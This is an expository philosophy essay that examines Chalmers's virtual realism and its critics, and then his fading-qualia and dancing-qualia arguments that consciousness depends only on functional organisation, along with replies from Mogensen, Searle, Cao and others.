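People spend hours in virtual worlds, where they drive cars, pick up coins and talk to friends. Chalmers (2018) argues in *The Virtual and the Real* that the objects in these worlds exist and that the events in them really happen, a position he calls virtual realism. The main alternative is virtual fictionalism, the view that a virtual dragon is no more real than a dragon in a novel. Chalmers expanded his case in the book *Reality+* (2022), which also considers whether our own world might be a simulation.

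Chalmers uses "virtual X" in a newer sense, to mean a computer-based version of an X, which leaves open whether it is also an X. In the older sense, a virtual X is almost an X but not quite, like a virtual tie in an opinion poll, so virtual objects would be unreal by definition. Chalmers thinks that a virtual library is a library but a virtual kitten is not a kitten. He still counts the virtual kitten as a real object of another kind, just as a rubber duck is a real object but not a duck.

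### Data structures on a server

Chalmers thinks virtual objects are digital objects. His main example is Second Life, an online world where people meet through virtual bodies called avatars. For each avatar, Second Life's servers hold a data structure, an organised set of values. Some of these values determine the avatar's apparent position, size and colour. When an avatar picks up a coin, the avatar's data structure interacts with the coin's.

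Chalmers argues that virtual objects must be digital objects, because virtual objects affect one another and users, and only digital objects really have these effects. He also argues from perception that two users with separate screens can see the same virtual coin, much as millions of people can see the same actor on their own televisions. The data structure causes both users' experiences, so that is what they both see. Chalmers doesn't consider either argument conclusive. A fictionalist can reply that the coin has effects only within a story, as Tolkien's Gandalf does, and that a representation of the coin causes any effects outside the story.

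Chalmers argues that the rose or avatar a user sees can be a data structure, even though a data structure is not red or 1.8 metres tall, because it has virtual properties. An ordinary rose is red because it produces reddish experiences in normal viewing conditions. A data structure is virtually red if it produces such experiences in the normal conditions for virtual reality, which at present means through a headset. Declos points out in *Virtual properties* that Chalmers defines some other virtual properties by what objects do to one another. For example, a virtual wall is virtually solid if other virtual objects can't pass through it.

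Similarly, two objects are close in virtual space roughly when they readily interact, wherever the hardware stores their data. In this sense, the membrane in Zeleny's simulation does enclose its catalysts.

### Calculators, conversations and money

Chalmers starts from his rule for simulations to decide when a virtual X is an X. In the paper, also published in French as *Le virtuel et le réel*, he concludes that a virtual calculator is a calculator as long as it reproduces how one works and not just how one looks.

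He then widens the rule, because virtual worlds usually involve real people, who bring their minds with them. He suggests that a virtual X is an X whenever being an X depends only on causal organisation and mental properties, and he calls such an X a causal/mental invariant. His examples include actions, philosophers and boredom. Somebody who gets bored at a virtual lecture, for instance, is really bored. A virtual car does not meet the condition, because it can move an avatar along a virtual road but cannot physically transport a person.

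Two friends who talk through their avatars in Second Life are having a real conversation. This is weak evidence about what computation alone can produce, because the friends do the understanding and the computer only carries their words, as a telephone would. If two programs exchanged the same sentences, it would be much less clear that they were having a conversation.

The philosopher Philip Brey proposed that a virtual X is an X if and only if X is an institutional kind, meaning one that exists through collective agreement, such as money. Chalmers rejects the "only if", because virtual calculators are calculators and virtual boredom is boredom, though neither exists by agreement. He finds the "if" plausible, because most institutional kinds also depend only on causal organisation and mental properties.

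Virtual money passes the test mainly because people treat it as money. Suppose a virtual world has gold and silver tokens that the program handles in exactly the same way. If users accept only the gold ones as payment, only the gold ones are money. The tokens' causal topology alone can't explain this difference, since it is the same for both. The explanation also has to include what users believe and expect, and what they do as a result.

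Someone could simulate the whole economy, including its users. If accepting a token is purely psychological, the simulated traders would really accept the tokens, and the tokens would be money among them. If acceptance also requires something that a simulation lacks, the traders would only appear to trade. So money is an organisational invariant only if the mental states it depends on are too. Boredom depends even more directly on the disputed claim about consciousness, because being bored requires feeling bored.

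### Simulated galaxies

Beisbart (2019) argues in *Virtual Realism* that Chalmers's view would make far too many things real. In his example, ten-year-old Tina asks for a cat, and her parents give her a headset with a virtual cat that purrs when she pets it. They tell her that the virtual cat is a real object. Tina replies that, if so, her father, who helps scientists run simulations, deals with real virtual galaxies every day.

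The galaxies come from simulations of how the universe developed. The program tracks particles of dark matter, which start almost evenly spread and gradually form clumps under gravity. Cosmologists interpret the large clumps as galaxies. A clump affects other clumps and what cosmologists see, just as the cat affects its surroundings and Tina.

Beisbart considers several differences between the galaxy and the cat but thinks none matters. Cosmologists don't usually wear headsets, but they could feed the same output into one, and astronomers study real galaxies on screens too. Most scientific simulations don't let anyone interfere once they have started, but neither of Chalmers's arguments for digital objects depends on interference. Scientific models are often highly simplified, but so are many objects in virtual worlds.

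Beisbart takes this as a reason to reject virtual realism, because other things being equal we should prefer a theory with fewer entities. He describes a fictionalist alternative based on Kendall Walton's example of children who agree to treat tree stumps as bears. Their game doesn't require any actual bears. In the same way, images on a screen or processes in the hardware could stand for cats and galaxies without there being any further objects.

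The objection is weak if a virtual galaxy is just the data that a cosmologist's computer stores, since fictionalists accept that the data exist. Declos notes that Chalmers's view can also mean that virtual objects depend on data without being identical to them. This version does add objects. Simulated galaxies may require it because, as Beisbart mentions, particles enter and leave a simulated galaxy, so no single block of data corresponds to it.

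In *The Virtual as the Digital*, Chalmers (2019) responded to Beisbart and other critics by developing his account of digital objects and data structures. Two users' software can show the same stored object in different colours, which complicates the account. Declos reports that Chalmers finds this no more problematic than an ordinary object looking different to different observers.

Another of Beisbart's examples is harder to answer. A computer can estimate an area by picking random points and counting how many fall inside it. Someone could describe this calculation as simulating a person throwing pebbles. If the description creates virtual pebbles, people can create new objects just by telling stories about calculations. If there are virtual pebbles only when the user thinks of the program that way, their existence depends on the user's point of view. A virtual realist could say that the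 data exist either way and that the description only determines whether "virtual pebbles" is a suitable name for them. This is reasonable, but it makes the pebbles rather like Walton's bears.

A simulated galaxy is not a galaxy, even if Beisbart is right that virtual realism implies it is a real object. A galaxy has an enormous mass, and no causal topology can give a simulation that mass.

### What designers leave out

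Chalmers's critics also question how much a virtual object has in common with the thing it is modelled on. In *Virtual Reality*, Juul (2019) argues that designers always implement only selected features of a thing. A virtual calculator can add, but nobody can use it as a paperweight, change its battery or spill orange juice on it.

Juul's most detailed example is a shooting gallery from a tutorial for Unity, a program for making games. The gallery's laser gun depends on two yes-or-no facts: whether the user has clicked and whether the user is looking at the target. No part of the program corresponds to the light in the beam. A real laser with a weak 10-milliwatt beam emits about 3 × 10¹⁶ photons a second, and Juul generously assumes that a 2018 computer can do 10¹³ calculations a second. Even at one calculation per photon, the computer would need almost an hour to simulate one second of the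 beam.

Juul concludes that every virtual object is partly fictional and calls such objects "half-real". He doesn't consider this a fault, because simplified objects are easier to understand and use, and he thinks much of the value of virtual worlds comes from how they differ from the ordinary one.

A virtual calculator can still be a calculator, because being a paperweight is not part of being a calculator, and Juul agrees that it really calculates. But his examples show that most virtual objects lack much of the causal topology of the things they are modelled on, as well as their material. A typical virtual car does not simulate pistons or fuel, so nothing in it corresponds to the working of an engine. It would therefore fail to be a car even if cars were organisational invariants. Calculators are unusual in that programmers can easily reproduce all the organisation that calculating requires.

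### Whether virtual cars are fictions

In *Reality+*, Chalmers gives five criteria for being real: existing, having causal powers, being independent of anyone's mind, being roughly as we believe it to be, and being a genuine member of its kind. He says that virtual objects typically meet all of these except genuineness, and he calls his position "80% realism". Koch argues in *Chalmers on virtual reality* that admitting virtual cars are not cars leads to fictionalism.

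Koch replies that some obvious fictions do equally well on these criteria. Suppose people dress up as Gandalf and Frodo and act out a scene in which Gandalf saves Frodo's life. The performers exist, affect one another and don't vanish when the audience leaves, and most spectators know what they are watching. The only criterion the performers fail is being genuinely Gandalf and Frodo, yet Gandalf's rescue of Frodo is still fictional.

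Chalmers explains such cases by saying that role-playing involves fiction whether or not it takes place in a virtual world. He sees no fiction in a conversation between two friends' avatars in Second Life. Koch extends the example by placing the avatars in a café near a beach, where a waiter brings them coffee. The friends really talk, but Koch considers the café, the beach and the coffee fictional.

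Koch also turns the argument from causal powers against Chalmers. Gandalf seems to have certain powers in the performance, and only the man in the costume really has them. By Chalmers's reasoning, that man would be Gandalf. Koch prefers object-fictionalism, according to which someone who says "Gandalf just saved Frodo's life" is making a claim about the performers, namely that what they did counts in the story as Gandalf saving Frodo. A remark about virtual coffee would similarly be a claim about the computer.

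Koch's comparison shows that causal powers are not enough to rule out fiction. However, his argument applies only to virtual objects that are not genuine. A virtual calculator gives a real sum without relying on a story, so by his own standard it is not a fiction. Koch and Chalmers agree that the café contains a data structure with real effects and nothing to drink, but they disagree about whether "virtual coffee" refers to the data or to an imaginary drink. Chalmers's reading seems more natural for a virtual coin that people buy and sell, and Koch's for a coffee that nobody can taste.

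### Hurricanes inside a simulated world

Chalmers says that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. But in *The Simulation Hypothesis* he says, "If we're in a simulation, the objects around us are real." By this he means that if our world has always been a simulation, its hurricanes are real hurricanes made of digital processes. These two claims appear to conflict.

He reconciles them with an account of how words get their meanings. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. The inhabitants call this liquid "water". Putnam argued that their word refers to XYZ, while ours refers to H₂O, because each community uses the word for the liquid around it. Chalmers says in *Précis of Reality+* that we should treat the language of a simulated Earth in roughly the same way.

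Suppose that Maya lives in an unsimulated world and Leo has spent his whole life in a simulation run by her laboratory. Maya learned the word "hurricane" from storms of air and water, and Leo learned it from digital storms. Maya can truly say that there are no hurricanes in the laboratory's computer while Leo truly says that a hurricane is approaching the coast, because "hurricane" refers to different things in their two languages. "Wet" differs in the same way, so Leo can also truly say that the storm has made him wet. Sandy, the student in Hofstadter's dialogue, was therefore right to claim that people inside a simulation could find its storms wet and to admit that these storms are not hurricanes in an outsider's sense.

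Leo could also run a hurricane model on a computer in his own world. The storm in his model and the storm outside his window would both be digital, but only the one outside would be a hurricane in his language, because the model would move none of what he calls air. So Chalmers's claim that simulated hurricanes are not hurricanes holds for Leo's simulations as well as Maya's. The claim implies that having a hurricane's causal topology is not enough to be a hurricane, but it doesn't rule out digital hurricanes.

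If our world is like Maya's, Leo's storms are not hurricanes in our sense. If we found out that our world was like Leo's, hurricanes would still have existed, and we would have discovered what they are made of. Virtual cars are not cars for the same reason that Leo's storms are not hurricanes to Maya. People who put on a headset learned the word "car" from physical cars, so they are in Maya's position.

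This account of meaning removes the contradiction, but Chalmers needs further premises to show that "hurricane" in Leo's language would refer to Leo's storms. His argument about photons has the same form. Photons are whatever plays the role that physics gives them. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play that role, so photons are digital entities. This assumes that physical theories describe only structure, and that a simulated universe has the same structure as an unsimulated one.

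Champagne (2024), in *The Virtual isn't Real*, denies that events in a simulation cause one another. When one video-game fighter appears to hit another, he argues, a computer produces both the punch and its apparent effect. He compares this to two houses that both get their electricity from the city, not from each other. The comparison fits the pictures on the screen, since one picture does not cause the next, but it fits the data less well, because the data representing the fist can affect the data representing the face, just as a simulated Jupiter affects a simulated Saturn.

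Champagne also points out that the real world is older than any machine and will outlast them all, and that a holographic tiger is a kind of hologram, not a kind of tiger. These points distinguish Maya's world from Leo's, but they don't show that Leo says anything false when he talks about hurricanes. Hanley (2016) doubts that Chalmers's view can defeat scepticism about the external world, basing his objection on what words for kinds of things mean. Even if he is right, Maya and Leo can still mean different things by "hurricane".

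In the blog post *Appearance and Reality*, Harnad accuses Chalmers of confusing virtual reality with computer simulation. In virtual reality, a living person wears goggles and gloves connected to a computer. If a programmer also simulates the person and the equipment, the result is only a simulation. Harnad adds that neither a simulated coconut nor a virtual one is a coconut. Chalmers can agree about the coconuts when an outsider is speaking, and his wider test already depends on users of virtual reality bringing real minds with them.

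Harnad's distinction still matters for Leo. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers discusses a biological brain that receives its inputs from a simulated world. Someone with such a brain could mean something by "hurricane" even if no program can have a mind. But Leo has no brain outside the program, so if a simulated person can't think or mean anything, he has no language in which his storms could count as hurricanes.

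## The replacement arguments that consciousness is an organisational invariant

Whether a simulated person such as Leo can think or feel depends on whether mental properties are organisational invariants. The question is simplest for psychological properties such as believing and remembering, which the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis defined by their causal roles.

Definitions of this kind can easily become circular. Searle describes this problem in behaviourism, an earlier theory that mental states are just patterns of behaviour. The belief that it is raining makes people carry umbrellas only if they want to stay dry, and wanting to stay dry makes them carry umbrellas only if they believe that umbrellas keep off the rain. Lewis's solution was to define all the states together, by writing down the whole pattern of causes and effects and replacing each mental word with a variable.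 A very small pattern might be that there are states x and y such that seeing rain causes x, having once caught a chill causes y, and x and y together make the person pick up an umbrella. Whatever state fills the place of x is the belief that it is raining, and whatever state fills the place of y is the wish to stay dry.

On this account, psychological properties are organisational invariants almost by definition. Whatever fills a causal role in a person's brain has a counterpart in any functional isomorph of that person, though this doesn't cover what the surroundings contribute, such as the rain.

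Searle rejects the definitions. He thinks only a system capable of consciousness has any psychology, and that we count unconscious beliefs as mental because they could have been conscious. If he is right, an isomorph has beliefs only if it can have experiences.

Phenomenal properties are not organisational invariants by definition, since it still makes sense to ask whether a state that plays the causal role of pain really hurts. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) therefore claims only that a law of nature connects experience with organisation. According to his principle of organisational invariance, any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience. He grants that an isomorph without experience is conceivable, and perhaps logically possible, but this does not refute a law of nature, just as the conceivability of a world without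 relativity does not refute Einstein's theory.

### Absent and inverted qualia

Philosophers call phenomenal properties qualia. Someone who thinks that experience depends on material can deny Chalmers's principle in two ways. A silicon isomorph of a person might have no qualia (absent qualia), or it might have different ones, such as experiencing blue where the person experiences red (inverted qualia).

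Arguments for absent qualia usually rely on an outlandish example. Ned Block imagined organising the population of China like a brain, with each person acting as a neuron, and found it bizarre to suppose that the whole would have experiences. Chalmers replies that it seems just as odd for 10¹¹ neurons to produce experience, and yet they do. He concedes that this exchange of intuitions ends in stalemate. He tries to break it with two replacement arguments, which are meant to show that anyone who denies organisational invariance has to accept something much stranger than a conscious population.

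### Replacing neurons one at a time

The first argument starts by supposing that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person has no experience, purely because of its material. Chalmers calls this isomorph Robot and describes a series of systems leading from himself to Robot. In the first, a chip replaces a single neuron and does the same local job. Tiny devices on the chip convert incoming electrical and chemical signals to digital form, and others convert the chip's output back for the neighbouring neurons. When a chip also replaces one of those neighbours, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. As the patches of silicon grow, chemical signalling remains only around their edges, and by the end there is none. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, contribute to the processing, chips replace them too.

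All the systems have the same organisation, and so they all behave in the same way. Chalmers imagines them at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans and bright red and yellow uniforms, with a throbbing headache. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person could exist without having any experience.
2. A series of systems leads from the person to the isomorph. Each differs from the next by one neuron, and all have the same organisation.
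3. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades away gradually.
4. It does not vanish suddenly.
5. If it fades gradually, some system in the series is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything it experiences.
6. The laws of nature do not allow such a system.
7. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

Chalmers calls the half-replaced system Joe. If experience fades, Joe might see pale pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hear a distant rumble where Chalmers hears a roar, and feel a twinge instead of a headache. Several shades of red that look different to Chalmers might look the same to Joe. But Joe still says the uniforms are vivid and complains about the noise and his headache. On a functional definition of judgement, he also sincerely judges that his experiences are intense.

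In ordinary cases, function changes along with experience. As a person falls asleep, their experience fades, but they also respond more slowly and do not usually claim to be wide awake. A dog's colour experience is presumably less rich than a human's, and a dog can also tell fewer colours apart. Joe, however, can still tell apart every shade that Chalmers can, so his experience would be fading while his ability to discriminate stayed the same. Chalmers considers this extremely implausible, because rational, attentive people can generally judge their own experiences correctly.

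### Sudden disappearance

If experience vanished at a single replacement, swapping one neuron and its chip back and forth would turn a whole field of experience on and off. One could even search inside the neuron for the few molecules that made the difference. Chalmers thinks that no known fundamental law contains such a jump, and that any particular place for it, such as 25 or 50 per cent silicon, would be arbitrary. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* similarly treats the implausibility of a sudden loss as evidence against strict biological essentialism, which ties consciousness to living tissue. This isn't enough by itself, because a biological essentialist can say that experience fades gradually.

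Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that experience that blinks on and off isn't absurd in itself. Some researchers have evidence that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. We wouldn't notice the gaps because we aren't conscious during them. This makes the blinking less bizarre, but it doesn't explain why one neuron should control it.

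Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, challenge the assumption that only an abrupt cause can have an abrupt effect. Their example, which Mogensen discusses, is a simple equation for the vividness of experience, H:

*dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵*

The left-hand side is the rate at which H changes, and L corresponds to the number of active neurons. When L is 0, H can settle at 1. As L falls to −0.25, that value falls smoothly to about 0.71. If L falls any further, H can't settle above zero, so it drops to zero. A tiny change in the number of neurons can therefore eliminate experience without any jump in the underlying law.

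The equation shows that a smooth law can have an abrupt long-run effect. But as Mogensen notes, Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that experience follows such an equation. He adds that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero as it falls. During the drop, the patient would have faint experiences while claiming to have vivid ones, so there would still be a Joe, if only briefly.

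### The patient who hears his own voice

Searle suggested another possible outcome, in a passage that Chalmers quotes from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). As the chips go in, the patient's experience shrinks, and he knows it. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees, he wants to cry out that he is going blind. Instead, he hears his voice say, beyond his control, that he sees a red object in front of him. This patient's beliefs about his experience are true, but they have no effect on his behaviour.

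Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could support the new beliefs. The remaining neurons are in exactly the states they would have been in without the operation, when they would have supported thoughts like "Nice basketball game". Searle is surely not suggesting that the chips support the patient's horror. So the patient could have the new beliefs only if beliefs did not depend on the brain at all.

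This reply works against anyone who thinks that a change of mind needs some change in what the brain is doing, and it doesn't require a functional definition of belief. It would seem quite arbitrary for Searle to say that the same activity in the same neurons amounts to enjoyment when they are connected to other neurons and to horror when they are connected to chips. He also considered a third outcome, in which the chips gradually paralyse the patient. Chalmers sets this aside because chips that caused paralysis would not have preserved the patient's organisation.

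In his later review, Searle objects that both of Chalmers's replacement arguments beg the question. If brain processes cause consciousness, a robot could have the right organisation without the right causes, and he sees nothing in the arguments to rule this out. He also claims that behaviour and consciousness can each occur without the other, citing patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome who are fully conscious but so completely paralysed that their doctors think they are brain-dead.

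Chalmers's principle concerns organisation at about the level of neurons, not just outward behaviour. The paralysed patients are not counterexamples to it, because their brains can have much the same organisation as anyone else's. The charge of begging the question is also too quick. Chalmers assumes that a rational being like Joe could not be so wrong about its experience, not that Robot is conscious. Searle can reject that assumption about Joe, but he then has to say what Joe's experience is like.

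### Whether Joe is rational

Some real patients are badly mistaken about their own experience. People with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind from damage to the brain's visual areas but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' belief-forming mechanisms are impaired, whereas Joe's work as well as any healthy person's. Joe doesn't make up stories or reason badly, and he seems sensible in conversation.

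According to Mogensen, Block objects that the processes by which Joe judges his own experience are misfiring completely, and that it would be natural to call this a pathology. Chalmers says that Joe is healthy because he has the same organisation as a healthy person. But that assumes organisation is all that matters here, which the argument is supposed to establish. Mogensen finds the objection understandable, though he would not be surprised if somebody could repair this part of the argument.

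As the objection points out, our evidence that rational people can judge their experiences correctly comes only from people whose brains consist entirely of living tissue. A critic who thinks that silicon changes experience without changing judgement will expect people's judgements to become unreliable as chips replace the tissue, and so has no reason to assume that Joe judges his experience correctly. Joe's testimony can't settle the question, because he would say the same things whether or not his experience had faded.

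Chalmers can still object that his opponent's view makes the match between experience and judgement in ordinary people look like luck. If our judgements would stay the same whatever happened to our experience, it is hard to see why they are ever right. But Chalmers faces this difficulty too. He holds that experience is not reducible to physical processes and that those processes fully explain what people say and judge, so he also needs a law of nature that keeps experience and judgement matched. He and his opponent disagree about whether that law refers to neurons.

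### Heaps and borderline cases

The argument resembles the ancient sorites puzzle. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so after enough removals a single grain is still a heap. A parallel argument about the brain would be that replacing one neuron never removes consciousness, so replacing all of them doesn't either. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents the replacement argument in roughly this form but opposes its conclusion.

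Chalmers denies that his version is a sorites argument. A sorites argument ignores the borderline cases between heaps and non-heaps, whereas he allows for a range of cases between vivid experience and none, and argues on separate grounds that the intermediate ones are impossible. This answer is fair, because he claims only that experience would have to become faint before a single replacement could end it, not that one replacement makes no difference.

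Mogensen accepts this answer but thinks borderline cases cause another problem. He considers a biological theory on which a vivid experience, E, is identical to a certain overall pattern of brain activity, N. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, since there is no exact proportion of neurons that an object needs to be a brain.

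He compares the series to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of Plato or a faint bronze of Aristotle.

In the same way, Mogensen says, it is indeterminate whether the half-replaced Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other, such as a pale or muffled one. Suppose the minimum share of neurons for being a brain could reasonably be set anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. A system with 80 per cent is then definitely a brain, and one with 20 per cent definitely is not. Three-quarters of the reasonable minimums count a system with 60 per cent as a brain, and a quarter count one with 40 per cent. On some theories of vagueness, "This system has E" likewise becomes less true by degrees as neurons are replaced. No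 step takes it from definitely true to definitely false, so experience does not vanish suddenly. No system is definitely conscious and mistaken about what it experiences, either.

Joe may still falsely insist that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen replies that Chalmers bases his claim about self-knowledge on observed cases, and nobody has observed an uncontroversial case of borderline consciousness. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that borderline consciousness is possible. Mogensen answers that consciousness presumably evolved by small steps. He adds that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so insisting on a sharp boundary for consciousness comes close to assuming that biological theories of consciousness are false.

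Epistemicism is the view that every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can discover. On this view, replacing one particular neuron with a chip would turn a brain into a non-brain, and vivid experience would vanish at that point. Mogensen tries to make this less strange by comparing it to writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly while pressing more and more lightly on the pencil. The writing gets fainter, but it describes the socks as just as bright until there is no sentence left. Experience might likewise represent a bright yellow uniform until there was nothing left to represent it.

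Mogensen argues that the patient would not notice the deterioration because people can hardly ever attend to an experience apart from what it represents. Someone who tries to examine an experience of a blue sky ends up looking at the sky. The example shows how a gradual change could have a sudden result, but only to someone who accepts this view of introspection.

### All or nothing

Mogensen's answer has to work whatever order the chips replace the neurons in. Its hardest case is one where the chips first replace all the neurons that deal with vision and no others. A biological theory seems to imply that the patient would then still hear the crowd and feel the headache but see nothing. He would still describe the uniforms and believe that he saw them, so he would be as wrong about his experience as Joe is.

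To avoid this, Mogensen relies on holism, the view that the parts of a person's experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, the neurons that process sound produce an experience of sound only as part of an overall pattern that binds together what the person sees, hears and feels. If that pattern still counts as brain activity after the visual neurons have gone, the patient has the whole original experience, including the colours; otherwise he has no experience at all. Ordinary blindness from brain damage is different because the overall pattern then contains no visual information.

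Even on a biological theory, then, a patient whose brain was still mostly living tissue could see vivid red with visual areas made entirely of silicon. Consciousness would still require neurons, but the experience of red would not require any neurons that deal with colour.

In an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen (2024) called the need for holism the greatest weakness of his reply and said he went back and forth on whether he could believe it. In the published version he presses Chalmers harder, who himself accepts a form of holism. Some of the best reasons to reject holism come from theories such as the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's, on which activity in a small region at the back of the brain can produce a visual experience by itself. But activity confined to that region need not be available to the processes people use to report and judge their experiences. If Lamme is right, healthy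 people may have experiences that they can't judge correctly, which would undermine Chalmers's case against Joe. Mogensen allows that there may be grounds for rejecting holism that don't have this effect.

### A switch between two circuits

Even if the first argument succeeds, it shows only that Robot has some experience. Robot might still see blue where the original person sees red. The systems between the two would then see intermediate colours, and they could all still be right about how intense their experiences are and which shades look different. Chalmers therefore offers a second argument, which he calls dancing qualia.

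Chalmers supposes that he has a red experience when he looks at an apple and that his silicon isomorph has a blue one. He compares the systems in which chips have replaced 0, 10, 20 per cent of his brain and so on up to 100. At least one of these ten steps must make a difference big enough for one person to notice, because ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to blue. So there are two systems that differ in only a tenth of their make-up but have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, Chalmers takes himself as one of them and calls the other Bill. Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has a neural one, and sees the apple as blue.

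A surgeon now installs a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch that determines which circuit affects the rest of his brain. While the neural circuit is in control, the backup does nothing and the apple looks red. Flipping the switch makes Chalmers the same kind of system as Bill, apart from an idle neural circuit, so the apple should then look blue. Flipping it back and forth would make the apple's apparent colour alternate between red and blue.

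But he wouldn't notice. The two circuits do the same job, so the rest of his brain carries on exactly as it would have if nobody had touched the switch. He does not flinch, pause or say that anything strange is happening. Chalmers finds it even harder to believe that someone paying full attention could miss such a change than that Joe could be wrong about his faded experience. He concludes that the two circuits must produce the same experience.

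The second argument also works against absent qualia. If Robot has no experience, two neighbouring systems in the series must differ noticeably in how vivid their experiences are, and switching between them would make colours go from bright to dull and back. In 1995 Chalmers thought this argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument, but Mogensen reports that he now thinks the fading qualia argument is better.

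Chalmers also warns that if unnoticed changes like this were possible, they might be happening to everyone all the time. Molecules in the brain constantly move and change without affecting what its circuits do. Someone who thinks a change of material can alter experience must explain why replacing neurons with silicon would do so when everyday molecular changes don't. A biological theorist can answer that a neuron with a few new molecules is still a neuron, but Chalmers considers any line drawn above the level of molecules unprincipled unless function determines where it falls.

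Building the switch would give neither side a reason to change its view. Chalmers says he would report a constant red, become more convinced than ever of his principle, and regard the evidence as hard to dispute seriously. But his opponents predict the same report and the same increase in conviction, since both depend only on organisation.

The argument leaves some gaps, which Chalmers acknowledges:

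- A much faster or slower circuit would not work in the same head, so a difference in speed could conceivably invert experience.
- So could a difference in history, since a switch can't change a person's past.
- If nine indistinguishable steps separate two similar shades of red, a switch could move experience one step without anyone noticing.
- Colours at the edge of vision could change while attention was elsewhere.

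Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for the laws of nature to allow inversions only in these cases. He also limits the size of the switched circuit, because switching half the brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. A tenth of the brain is small enough to make this unlikely, and the area responsible for colour is probably smaller still.

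### A change of experience and an experience of change

Several critics deny that anyone in the story fails to notice anything. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, accept that it would be very implausible for colours to dance before a person's eyes without the person noticing, but they argue that the switch doesn't have this effect. They call the subject CarboBob when he uses his original visual cortex and SiliBob when he uses the silicon copy. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one. The experience changes when the switch moves, but it doesn't follow that either of them experiences a change.

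To notice the change, SiliBob would have to remember that the apple used to look red. But experiences are not physical things that a brain can store, at least on Chalmers's own view. Van Heuveln and colleagues suggest that people instead remember a colour by partly reactivating the mechanisms with which they saw it. SiliBob's mechanisms are silicon, so when he thinks back a moment, he remembers a blue apple. Nothing seems to him to have changed, and he is right to say that his present experience matches his memory.

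They support this with a more extreme case in which a machine instantly replaces Bob's whole brain with a silicon copy. SiliBob would be in the same state even if CarboBob had never existed, so whether CarboBob saw red a moment earlier cannot affect what SiliBob experiences. Harnad objects to dancing qualia for a different reason, which is that feeling may be like motion, which some implementations have and others lack.

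The point about memory is serious because it explains in detail how someone could miss such a large change. But SiliBob is still wrong to believe that the apple has looked the same throughout. Van Heuveln and colleagues can call this an error about CarboBob's experience rather than SiliBob's own, but that is hard to accept when the switch affects only a small part of the cortex and everything else in Bob's head continues as before.

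A variant of the experiment doesn't depend on memory. Each side of the brain receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field, so a surgeon could fit the switch only to the circuits for the left half. When Bob looks at a plain red wall and the switch is flipped, he experiences the left half as blue and the right half as red at the same time, but he still judges that the wall is the same colour all over. A defender of inverted qualia could reply that replacing half the circuits doesn't change half the experience. That reply depends on something like Mogensen's holism, so it faces the same difficulties.

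### Whether a chip could do a neuron's job

Both arguments assume that something other than a neuron could do exactly what a neuron does. This seems easy if a neuron only adds up electrical signals and then either fires or doesn't. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that forty years of neuroscience have shown this picture to be much too simple.

Some signals in the brain are chemicals such as nitric oxide, a gas that diffuses through the tissue instead of travelling along a connection. ATP, which cells use for energy, also carries messages between them. Glial cells called astrocytes help regulate the connections between neurons, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. A single branch of a neuron can release chemicals in response to local activity that rarely if ever affects the rest of the cell. Neurons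 also change their structure as they work, which alters how they respond later. Cao concludes that the brain's metabolism and its information processing are too closely connected for many other materials to do the same job.

The diffusing gas is a problem early in Chalmers's series, when a digital link replaces the chemical one between two neighbouring chips. If a gas from one of the original neurons would also have reached a third cell, the chips must keep producing it until chips have replaced every cell it affects. They may also have to use up and release energy-carrying molecules when a neuron would, and a chip that did all this would have to be rather like a cell.

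Chalmers's reply to such doubts is that if silicon can't do what neurons do, then a silicon isomorph of a brain is impossible, and his principle doesn't apply to silicon systems that aren't isomorphs. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle. But if she is right and the relevant grain is very fine, the principle could be true without applying to anything except brains. Similarly, whether a key opens a particular lock might depend only on the key's shape, even if just one metal can hold that shape.

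A coarser grain would make replacement easier. Chalmers requires only a level fine enough to determine how a system is disposed to behave, so a chip would not have to reproduce chemistry that made no difference to those dispositions. Cao is sceptical that such a level exists for a whole human mind, but she is more optimistic about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, where fewer of the brain's properties matter. This is partly an empirical question, and reproducing one of the brain's abilities in a computer does not show that its neurons could be replaced.

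### What the arguments would establish

If the arguments are sound, a system's material affects its experience only by affecting its organisation. It doesn't follow that experience and organisation are the same thing. Chalmers calls his position nonreductive functionalism and says it is compatible with some forms of physicalism and with property dualism, the view that experience is a further feature of the world that physical facts do not logically guarantee.

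He doesn't claim more for two reasons. First, Joe and the dancing colours seem intelligible, even though he thinks they could never occur. Second, even if they were contradictory, the arguments would start from the observation that some system with a human organisation is conscious. They would rule out a world where one such system has experiences and another has none, but not a world with different laws where no such system has any.

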